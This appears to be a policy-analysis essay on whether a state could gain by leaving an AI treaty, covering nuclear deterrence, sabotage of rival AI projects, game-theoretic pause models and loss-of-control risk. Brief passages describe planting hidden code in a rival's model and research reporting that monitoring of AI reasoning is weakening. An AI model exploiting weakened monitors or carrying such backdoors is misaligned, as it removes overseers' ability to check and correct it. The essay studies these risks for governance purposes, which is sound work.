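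The leader might instead try to get what it wants without giving its rival a reason to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear states tolerate some serious attacks. In June 2025, Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy nuclear-capable Russian bombers. Russia had long warned that a conventional attack on such forces could provoke a nuclear response, as Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out, but it did not use nuclear weapons.

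A state with better AI could try something similar against its rival's AI programme. It might repeatedly corrupt training runs or damage chip factories, keeping each attack too small to justify nuclear war. If this extended its lead from months to many years, it would have time to build the satellites, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike requires. This is more plausible than a sudden superweapon, but it would work only if the rival kept tolerating the attacks even as it realised what they were for.

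Economic pressure, propaganda and cyberattacks have a poor record of forcing nuclear states to give up vital interests. Superintelligence might make all of them more effective. It could persuade a rival's citizens to distrust their government, or offer the rival's leaders wealth and medical treatments that no one else could provide. The rival might then make large concessions voluntarily. But such pressure would amount to a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense only if it worked even when the rival's leaders believed their country's independence was at stake.

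### The danger of expecting a disarming strike

A state can act as if it were vulnerable even when it isn't. In the same collection as Fearon, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. A treaty exit could lead rivals to assume the worst, especially if the departing government had said that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world.

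Within days, the rival could send more submarines to sea, move its mobile launchers away from their bases and load extra warheads onto its missiles. These steps would make a disarming strike much harder long before the leader could build new sensors or interceptors. They would also look like preparations for war, and crews moving weapons in a hurry would have more accidents.

Other precautions are more dangerous. A government that feared losing contact with its forces might let junior officers decide when to fire. It might also adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A government facing missiles that could arrive in ten minutes would have less time to make that judgement. An attacker's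 attempts to interfere with the sensors could also make false alarms more likely.

In a severe crisis, both sides might see an advantage in firing early. The weaker side could fear that its weapons wouldn't survive if it waited, while the stronger side could attack because it expected the weaker one to fire. Fearon thinks this is more likely than a planned attack by a leader who believes AI has made victory safe. The risk could peak while the stronger side's AI can't yet disarm its rival, because the rival would expect its position to get worse.

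Software improvements would make it difficult for the leading state to reassure its rivals. Inspectors can count interceptors and satellites, but a new program for finding launchers might run on computers that intelligence agencies already use. If the leading state truthfully denied having such a program, it would struggle to prove that it had none.

### Who would be protected?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some of their arsenals are much easier to destroy than others. Britain normally has one ballistic missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker that found and sank it and struck the others in port could remove most or all of Britain's ability to retaliate. North Korea's small arsenal would also be more vulnerable to missile defences than Russia's or China's.

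The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Those promises would be harder to believe if an enemy's AI made American retaliation less certain. They would also offer little protection against the United States if it were the state that left the treaty.

Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, so a state with a short AI lead could attack them without risking nuclear retaliation, unless another nuclear power chose to intervene. Taiwan is the most important uncertain case because of its chip factories. It has no nuclear weapons, and the United States has no formal commitment to defend it.

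## Could other states stop a sprint by sabotage or force?

A rival's nuclear weapons might protect it from attack, but they would not stop the departing state from training AI. Other states could try to disable the sprint before the departing state's AI became good enough to defend it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to make such a bid.

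MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and adds that sabotage can deter even if the victim never finds out who did it.

Rivals would begin with espionage to learn how far the project had got. They could then turn to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down, but the mildest attacks are the least likely to stop a determined government.

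### What the MIRI draft would allow

Scher and colleagues write a similar threat into their draft treaty. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state is working on superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to start. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

Except in emergencies, states should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacks must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

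Under Article XV, a state that leaves the treaty remains a legitimate target for attack if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. It can avoid an attack by giving up or disabling its chips during the 12-month notice period.

Some of the draft's safeguards would be weak in this situation. Members promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, but a state that has left makes no such promise. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution. The treaty's Executive Council, which reviews whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, would start with only two members, the United States and China. If one of them left before the council had grown and the other attacked it, the attacker would be the only member reviewing the attack.

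The legal basis is also open to dispute. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI model is one.

### Does exit provide a clear trigger?

In an ordinary AI race, rivals would struggle to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. A state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

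Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, since the final stage might go too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this stage lasting months to years. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke it, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, because potential attackers have had many other reasons for restraint.

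Abecassis would prefer earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. Expelling treaty inspectors from those data centres would be similarly visible, and it would happen on a known date, probably months before the departing state had a model clearly better than the old frontier. Rivals could prepare during those months and during whatever time automated research then took.

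Exit alone would not prove that a state was building superintelligence, since its government might be tired of inspections or want a better deal. Leaving while refusing to give up the chips would be a stronger trigger for sabotage or force. Even then, a state could create doubt by "suspending" inspections without formally withdrawing, much as Russia did with New START.

If leaving the treaty openly became too dangerous, a state might cheat in secret instead. That would still help its rivals, because a hidden project would take years to do what the United States could do openly in months.

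### What could rivals see?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that rivals might miss a breakthrough, or mistake harmless work for a dangerous project and attack it. For example, American officials might think that China was stockpiling chips for superintelligence when it was actually building a national cloud service.

Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

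Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. But the MIRI essay also argues that rivals may need those inspections to know when to make the threat.

A treaty avoids this circle because the inspections come first. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would receive everything that inspectors learned, including chip registers. On the day of exit, each would know where the other's large data centres were. This knowledge would stay useful for months, since the exiting state could not quickly build new sites with enough power and cooling.

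Rivals would quickly lose track of what the departing state's AI chips were doing. From outside, a data centre serving customers may look much like one running thousands of AI researchers. Spies could help them find out, unless the state had secured its AI companies before leaving the treaty.

Governments might also hesitate to give a potential attacker such a detailed map. After the June 2025 attacks on its enrichment sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. An attack on AI data centres could similarly leave rivals without the information they needed to judge whether it had worked.

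### How long would the damage last?

Rivals would only need to delay the sprint long enough to catch up, negotiate or restore the treaty.

Cyberattacks might not achieve even that. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. Engineers who discovered a corrupted training run could go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

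The table applies the two earlier rules for how research speed depends on compute. It assumes that a sprint has three months of work left when the attack comes, that nobody replaces the lost chips, and that progress does not otherwise accelerate.

| Share of chips destroyed | Time to finish under Gan's rule | Time to finish under the Plan A team's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3.2 months | 3.3 months |
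| 50% | 4.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 67% | 5.2 months | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 9.5 months | 15 months |
| 99% | 2.5 years | 6 years |

An attack as limited as Stuxnet would delay the sprint by about a week. Destroying half the chips would delay it by only one or two months, because researchers could use the remaining chips for the most useful experiments. To delay the sprint by more than six months, rivals would have to destroy most of the country's AI compute.

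A smaller attack could still change who was ahead. If the United States left the treaty with three quarters of the world's compute and then lost two thirds of it, it would have only as much as all other states combined. The United States might then strike back at their data centres. If both sides slowed down equally, it would keep its lead, and the others would take longer to reach the level it had already reached.

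A chip embargo would make the damage from an attack last longer. The leaver could replace a 90% loss in a little over eight months if its stock had been doubling every nine months, deliveries continued as before, and it had somewhere to put the new chips. Without deliveries, it would have to finish the sprint with the chips it had left. An embargo that did little on its own in the first six months could therefore matter a great deal after an attack.

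Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. Both teams kept developing AI, but more slowly, and Abecassis had never seen sabotage or even physical strikes halt development in these games. The number of games was limited, and players and organisers had to guess how well each attack would work.

Sabotage might do more harm by making the departing state distrust its own AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that China might plant hidden code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The US government might then hesitate to use the model for military work, and checking the model could take up much of a short lead.

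Rivals could also benefit from stealing a model's weights. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts such theft as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft would not require destroying anything on the other country's territory.

### Would a nuclear power believe the threat?

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents for Protective Actions. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

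North Korea is a closer precedent for leaving a treaty. Inspectors knew its reactor at Yongbyon well, and almost four years passed between its exit from the NPT and its first nuclear test, but nobody attacked. North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul, so attacking would have been dangerous even before the country tested a bomb. Governments might accept more risk to stop a state that seemed close to dominating the world.

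Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival. They also think rivals could show their resolve through small attacks before trying larger ones. A threat of small attacks is more credible, but such attacks might delay the sprint by only a week. Destroying 90% of the chips would require attacking many sites in a nuclear-armed country.

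Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first estimate is a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, Delaney gives a 60% chance of attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months and, if those happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

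Delaney was considering an ordinary race, but a treaty could raise the first two figures. China would probably have signed because it already took superintelligence seriously, and exit would give it a date on which to act. If, for illustration, the first figure rose to 95% and the second to 80%, the total would be 46%. Even then, an American government planning to leave would have slightly better than even odds of avoiding that outcome.

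The threat might also fail because the state leaving the treaty had little to lose. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged by rivals. It may therefore prefer to continue and risk sabotage. This objection is weaker under MIRI's draft, which lets members keep using existing AI, because a state whose data centres were destroyed would lose those services as well as its sprint.

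Countries other than China might also attack. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to use sabotage, since it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might choose outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. They add that even allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control.

A departing government that expected sabotage might attack first, perhaps by disabling its rivals' hacking teams on the day it left. Its rivals could foresee this and act earlier. AI Frontiers warns that this kind of reasoning could push both sides into a conflict neither wanted.

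### Could the leaver protect its sprint?

A state could spread its chips over many sites, so that no single attack would destroy many of them. It would have trouble doing this quickly after leaving the treaty, because it would need new sites with enough power, and engineers would have to coordinate training over slower connections. If it moved the chips before leaving, inspectors would notice.

Burying data centres would also take too long for a six-month sprint. Hendrycks and Khoja say data centres are so large and produce so much heat that they are hard to bury. The effort would divert money and time from research. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Building them in remote places would make an attack less deadly, and Plan A goes further by putting each side's chips where the other can destroy them without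 striking the owner's home territory.

Better software would be harder to counter. Rivals might see no construction or unusual deliveries during a software intelligence explosion. It would still need existing chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments, and rivals could attack those chips. But the state could keep copies of its models and discoveries elsewhere. If better software had made each chip ten times as useful and an attack destroyed 90% of the chips, the rest could do as much work as the whole stock did on the day of exit.

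Rivals would do the most lasting damage by attacking early, before the software had improved. But at that point they might know only that a government had expelled inspectors and kept its chips running. If they waited for proof that the government's AI was improving dangerously fast, destroying the same number of chips would set its development back much less.

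## Who gains more from leaving, the leader or the follower?

Embargoes, counter-sprints and sabotage all make leaving a treaty less attractive. A government would leave only if staying looked worse, and the value of staying depends on whether the state is ahead or behind.

### Why a leading state might leave

A leading state might expect to win if it left the treaty. In the earlier calculation, where the United States sprints with three quarters of the world's compute, all other states together are only a fifth of the way when it finishes. A president who believed those numbers could see the treaty as the last obstacle to winning.

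A leading state might also leave because its lead is shrinking. The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a Senate subcommittee that the American lead in AI had been "comfortable" in 2020 but that the gap had begun to "close significantly" by 2024. A treaty could shrink the lead faster. Plan A deliberately lets other countries catch up, and even under a complete freeze a follower could catch up faster each year if its stock of chips kept growing. A leader that expects its rival to draw level in five years may prefer to race while it is still ahead.

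But the leader also has more to lose by leaving. A freeze keeps it in first place without the expense and danger of a race, and if it leaves, its rival is free to start racing too.

### Why a follower might leave or stay

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Japan keep only three tonnes of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving. It then built the two largest battleships in history. The United States replied with a far bigger building programme, and by 1941 Japanese planners knew that the new American ships would soon leave Japan too far behind to catch up.

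According to *MAD problem*, the "unequal treaties" that China signed in the 19th century have made Chinese officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second place. The article also cites Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think China will refuse any slowdown that keeps it in second place permanently.

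A follower may also believe it can still win. Chris McGuire, who led American AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that China thinks it can surpass the United States. McGuire adds that both governments care about reducing AI risks, but care more about leading in AI.

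A follower that expects to lose the race has the strongest reason to stay in the treaty. The treaty stops its rival from finishing first, and if the follower leaves, the leader will probably restart with more chips and better models. The follower would also lose access to much of what it now copies.

Limits may hold China back less than they would a state trying to build superintelligence. Chan says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and are more interested in putting AI to use. Such a government could accept a cap on frontier models for a long time, unless it suspected the other side of cheating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that if Beijing restrained its own companies while believing American ones were secretly advancing, it would have "every reason to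 defect".

### The fear of an outsider

A country that never joined the treaty could give the leader and the follower the same reason to leave, as China did with the INF Treaty. When the United States left in 2019, its formal reason was Russian violations, but American officials also complained about China, which had never joined. An American admiral had told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have broken the treaty's limits.

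International law might even allow such an exit. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for signing, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Finke thinks a likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. However, states that had discussed this danger while drafting the treaty could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it.

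The danger from outside the treaty was small in 2026, because more than four fifths of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and China. It would grow if the treaty's members stopped advancing for years while outsiders kept buying chips. The members might then do better to raise the treaty's limits together than to leave one by one.

### A game with four outcomes

Gan quantifies these motives with a simple game. Two states have agreed to pause, and each can either keep pausing or secretly advance. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each state.

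| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each state and that complete strategic control is worth another 4. The two states would split control equally if both paused or both raced. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. The four values are therefore:

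- mutual restraint: 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- unanswered breakout: 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- open race: 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the rival advances: 80% × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Inspections can change the result. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other state restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. A state that cheats therefore stands to gain 0.7 if it succeeds and lose 1.5 if it fails. With a 32% chance that inspectors catch it in time, cheating is worth exactly as much as complying:

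32% × 1.0 + 68% × 3.2 = 2.5

A state that calculates this way has no reason to cheat if the chance is any higher. But at that threshold, a state that cheats still has a 68% chance of success. The deterrent works only on governments that weigh the outcomes roughly as Gan does. A government that cared more about control, or worried less about catastrophe, might still cheat.

### Why the agreement expires

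Better inspections would improve the odds, but they cost money and effort. Suppose inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other state has *w* months in which a response would still work. The chance that they discover it in time is

1 − e^(−m × w)

For this to reach 32%, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. Gan sets the cost of inspections to each state at 27 × *m*. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so neither state will accept a rate *m* above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, which is one discovery every 18 months on average. The response window *w* must therefore be at least 0.383 / (1.5 / 27), or about 6.9 months.

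At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has time to respond. Even with as many inspections as the two states will pay for, 51% of such breakouts would succeed. The follower's catch-up time falls as its stock of chips grows, reaching 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

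Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the date changes a lot when the assumptions change. The table's last column gives the final month in which the agreement can hold.

| Change from the main example | Response window at the start, in months | Window needed, in months | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
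| Inspections cost half as much | 12 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | 12 | 13.8 | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal safety research | 12 | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Leader would get 45% of control | 12 | 5.4 | 25.7 |
| Leader would get 55% of control | 12 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Leader would get 60% of control | 12 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 6.9 | Never holds |
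| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6 | 6.9 | Never holds |

The last two rows need a different definition of success because, if both states pause at the same level, a cheater is ahead on the first day. Gan therefore asks how much progress the cheater must make before its lead is decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the other state never has the 6.9 months it needs. By Gan's equations, halving the cost of inspections would let such an agreement hold for about 11 months. Short leads would be most dangerous to a treaty between equals.

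Unequal stakes make the follower more likely to cheat. If the leader would get 60% of control, complying is worth 2.9 to the leader and 2.1 to the follower. An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to either, so the follower would gain 1.1 from one and the leader only 0.3. To deter the follower, inspectors need a 43% chance of catching it in time, compared with 17% for the leader. With a share above about 69%, the leader would rather comply even if nobody would respond to a breakout.

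That result depends on the treaty preserving each side's share. Suppose a leader with 60% expects its share to fall to 40% while the treaty lasts. Complying is then worth only 2.1 to the leader, which has as much to gain from a breakout as the follower did.

### What changes when the exit is open

Gan's game is about secret cheating, but rivals can see an open exit without inspectors, so the departing state gains only if they respond too slowly or choose not to respond. With Gan's payoffs, leaving openly is worthwhile only if the chance of no effective response is above 68%. If the leader would get 60% of control, that threshold falls to 57% for the follower and rises to 83% for the leader.

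A follower would struggle to get odds that good. If it left at the start of a pause, the leader would have about a year to respond, and a prepared government could have a new model in three or four months. The follower would succeed only if doubt or politics kept the leader from responding in time. Its odds would be better if it waited until later in the pause or had nearly as much compute as the leader.

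The leader has less to gain from leaving than a follower does, but a better chance of success. In Gan's game, a timely response restores an even contest. But in the earlier simulations of a sprint by the leader, followers that responded at once were still well behind when the leader finished, so a prompt response may not be enough to win.

Rivals might also decide that a race is not worth joining. In the main example, responding is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But by Gan's formula, a follower that expected to get less than a third of control would do better to wait. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under those risks, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout during the first six months. After that, safety research done during the pause would have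 made a race safe enough to join.

The game leaves out sabotage and embargoes, which would let rivals punish an exit without racing. Both would make leaving less attractive, especially for a follower that depends on foreign chips.

### How Washington and Beijing describe the race

Officials have not had a treaty to consider leaving, but their statements give some idea of what they want from a lead. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, defines the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A sprint would be a poor way to win that race because it would take chips away from customers and alarm the countries meant to buy them.

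Some Americans want both a US lead and limits. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October 2026 and warned against pursuing it at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). James Lankford, a Republican senator, told Semafor that talks with China should lead to "some kind of international agreement". In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would settle for exchanging technical practices and avoid anything like arms control.

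Published Chinese commentary is more suspicious. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (September 2026) relayed Chinese experts' view that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI aim to contain China. The columnist Chen Xia told Asia Times to expect "toothless" clauses on risk because the United States would not compromise on export controls. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Chen is a private commentator, so neither is good evidence of what China's leaders would accept.

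McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks at the two governments' only dialogue on AI safety under Biden, in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This is one side's account, but it fits a follower that cares most about catching up.

### Would a two-year lead make a deal easier?

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that American policymakers want to extend their lead to as much as two years before negotiating an AI agreement with China. Mahmood names no source for this, and much of the column's wording closely follows McGuire's articles. McGuire proposed the idea in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and argued that tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, which would give China more reason to accept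 limits. McGuire was a former official, and the proposal was not US policy. McGuire also thought a narrow dialogue on safety could begin in the meantime.

The proposal rests on McGuire's reading of history, in which nearly every nuclear agreement between Washington and Moscow preserved a rough balance. The main exception was the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted those terms after concluding that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire knows of no case in which a trailing state accepted limits on a strategically critical technology while it still thought it could win.

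Gan's game complicates this advice. A longer lead gives the United States more time to respond if China breaks out, which helps an agreement last. But if it also gives the United States a larger share of control, China has more reason to cheat. McGuire expects superior American AI to deter cheating by making it easier to detect and punish, which in Gan's terms would make inspections cheaper.

Parity may help two rivals sign an agreement, as it did in the Cold War, but in Gan's game near-equal rivals have the least time to respond to a breakout. Nuclear treaties could survive short response times because a few extra missiles changed little.

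McGuire's plan deals mainly with the danger that China would cheat, but China would also have to consider that the United States might leave. If the United States were two years ahead when the treaty began, China might be unable to stop it from winning.

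## Would fear of losing control of AI deter a sprint?

A state that left a treaty in order to build superintelligence would have to control the AI as well as finish ahead of its rivals. A government that expected to lose control might stay in the treaty even if it thought it could win the race.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that make a race attractive, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. On these assumptions, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to take over their own country.

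The racing state could also lose control of the AI. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too, so losing control of a more decisive weapon would be worse.

Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive advantage would also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, so a lead would probably become decisive only if AI improved extremely fast. Engineers would then have little time to develop ways of controlling it, and methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable one. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

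A government would find it hard to deny that losing control of AI would be severe, but it could reject the argument that it is likely. It might trust its engineers to control even rapidly improving AI, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. It might also sprint for something less than superintelligence, such as much better cyberweapons, and expect to stop before it lost control.

Fear of defeat could also outweigh fear of losing control. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might face a similar choice under their draft treaty. Leaders could stay in the treaty and risk a rival's secret project, or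 leave and risk building superintelligence themselves.

Inspections could change that decision. If they convinced American leaders that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, holding back would be safer. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it waits while the other races. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But that threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint five times as much as winning, whereas in Gan's game winning is worth more than restraint.

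### Why a sprint could make AI more dangerous

Testing takes time, and a state with a six-month lead has little to spare. In Gan's model of this trade-off, safety research reduces the danger at every later stage of development. Gan assumes that a full-speed sprint has a 75% chance of catastrophe, based on an example by the AI Futures Project. A year of safety research before the sprint would cut the risk to 40%. By Gan's equations, six months would cut it only to about 57%, and would use up a typical lead. The 75% figure is a judgement at the high end of the range Gan considers, which also includes 25%.

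AI might also do research faster than people could check it. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. A state that relied on thousands of AI systems to do research during a sprint would depend heavily on this kind of monitoring.

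Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch, since outside experts could not examine the models. Keeping the AI inside the project would not help, because AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself.

Officials might also bypass their own safeguards. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to human-level AI. Participants who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures.

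A government might hope to get most of the benefit and stop before the most dangerous stage. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month sprint. Stopping before that second half would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 29%. But the government would have to recognise the right moment, using monitoring that might no longer work well, and then stop while its rivals were catching up.

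### How competition affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how rivalry can lead each side to take more risk than it would like. Each team in the paper's model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

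How much a team minds losing depends on its enmity *e*. If *e* is 0, it does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses

s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it takes only 30% of the possible precautions, because if it took more, its rival could win by taking none. It therefore has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With half the enmity, its rival would be less willing to gamble, so the leader could double its precautions.

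The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. In the first two rows, dropping all precautions raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. In the last row, capability matters twice as much.

| Situation | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
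| Rival's success is as bad as a disaster | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Rival's success is half as bad | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| As bad as a disaster, but capability matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when the rivals are less hostile to each other and when cutting corners gives little advantage. Teams are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Under a treaty, inspectors would have told each side a lot about the other's chips and models. If the two sides were nearly level, that knowledge could encourage both to take risks after an exit.

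A state with a large lead could take more precautions, but only by giving up some of that lead. The model probably overstates this trade-off, since some safety work also makes AI more useful. It also describes teams that are already racing, whereas a state in a treaty can still decide not to start.

### How much risk would make leaving unattractive?

Gan's payoffs give a rough answer. Suppose a government puts the chance of catastrophe at *p* if it leaves and nobody responds. Leaving is then worth

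5 × (1 − p) − 0.8

and mutual restraint is worth 2.5. The two are equal when *p* is 34%. Gan does not give this threshold, but it follows from the same assumptions as the rest of the game. Above 34%, a government would rather keep the treaty even if it were certain that it could win.

The threshold depends on how much the government values control. Gan makes complete control worth four times as much as survival. If it were worth only twice as much, the threshold would fall to 20%, and at eight times as much, it would rise to 43%. The threshold could never pass 55%, however much the government valued control, because the government would also keep its half share under restraint.

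Fear of defeat matters only if the government thinks its rival might break out of the treaty anyway. The table, also calculated from Gan's payoffs, shows the highest risk of losing control of AI at which leaving would still be worthwhile. It assumes that leaving first would prevent the rival's breakout.

| Chance that the rival will break out successfully | If the defeated state survives without control | If defeat is as bad as catastrophe |
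|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 42% | 45% |
| 50% | 53% | 61% |
| 100% | 72% | 88% |

A government that was certain its rival would break out and considered defeat as bad as catastrophe would therefore accept almost any risk. Good inspections would lower the maximum risk it would accept back towards 34%.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches much lower thresholds. Building superintelligence stops being worthwhile at a 10% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. Gan's threshold is so high because, measured against restraint, catastrophe in his game is only about twice as bad as winning is good.

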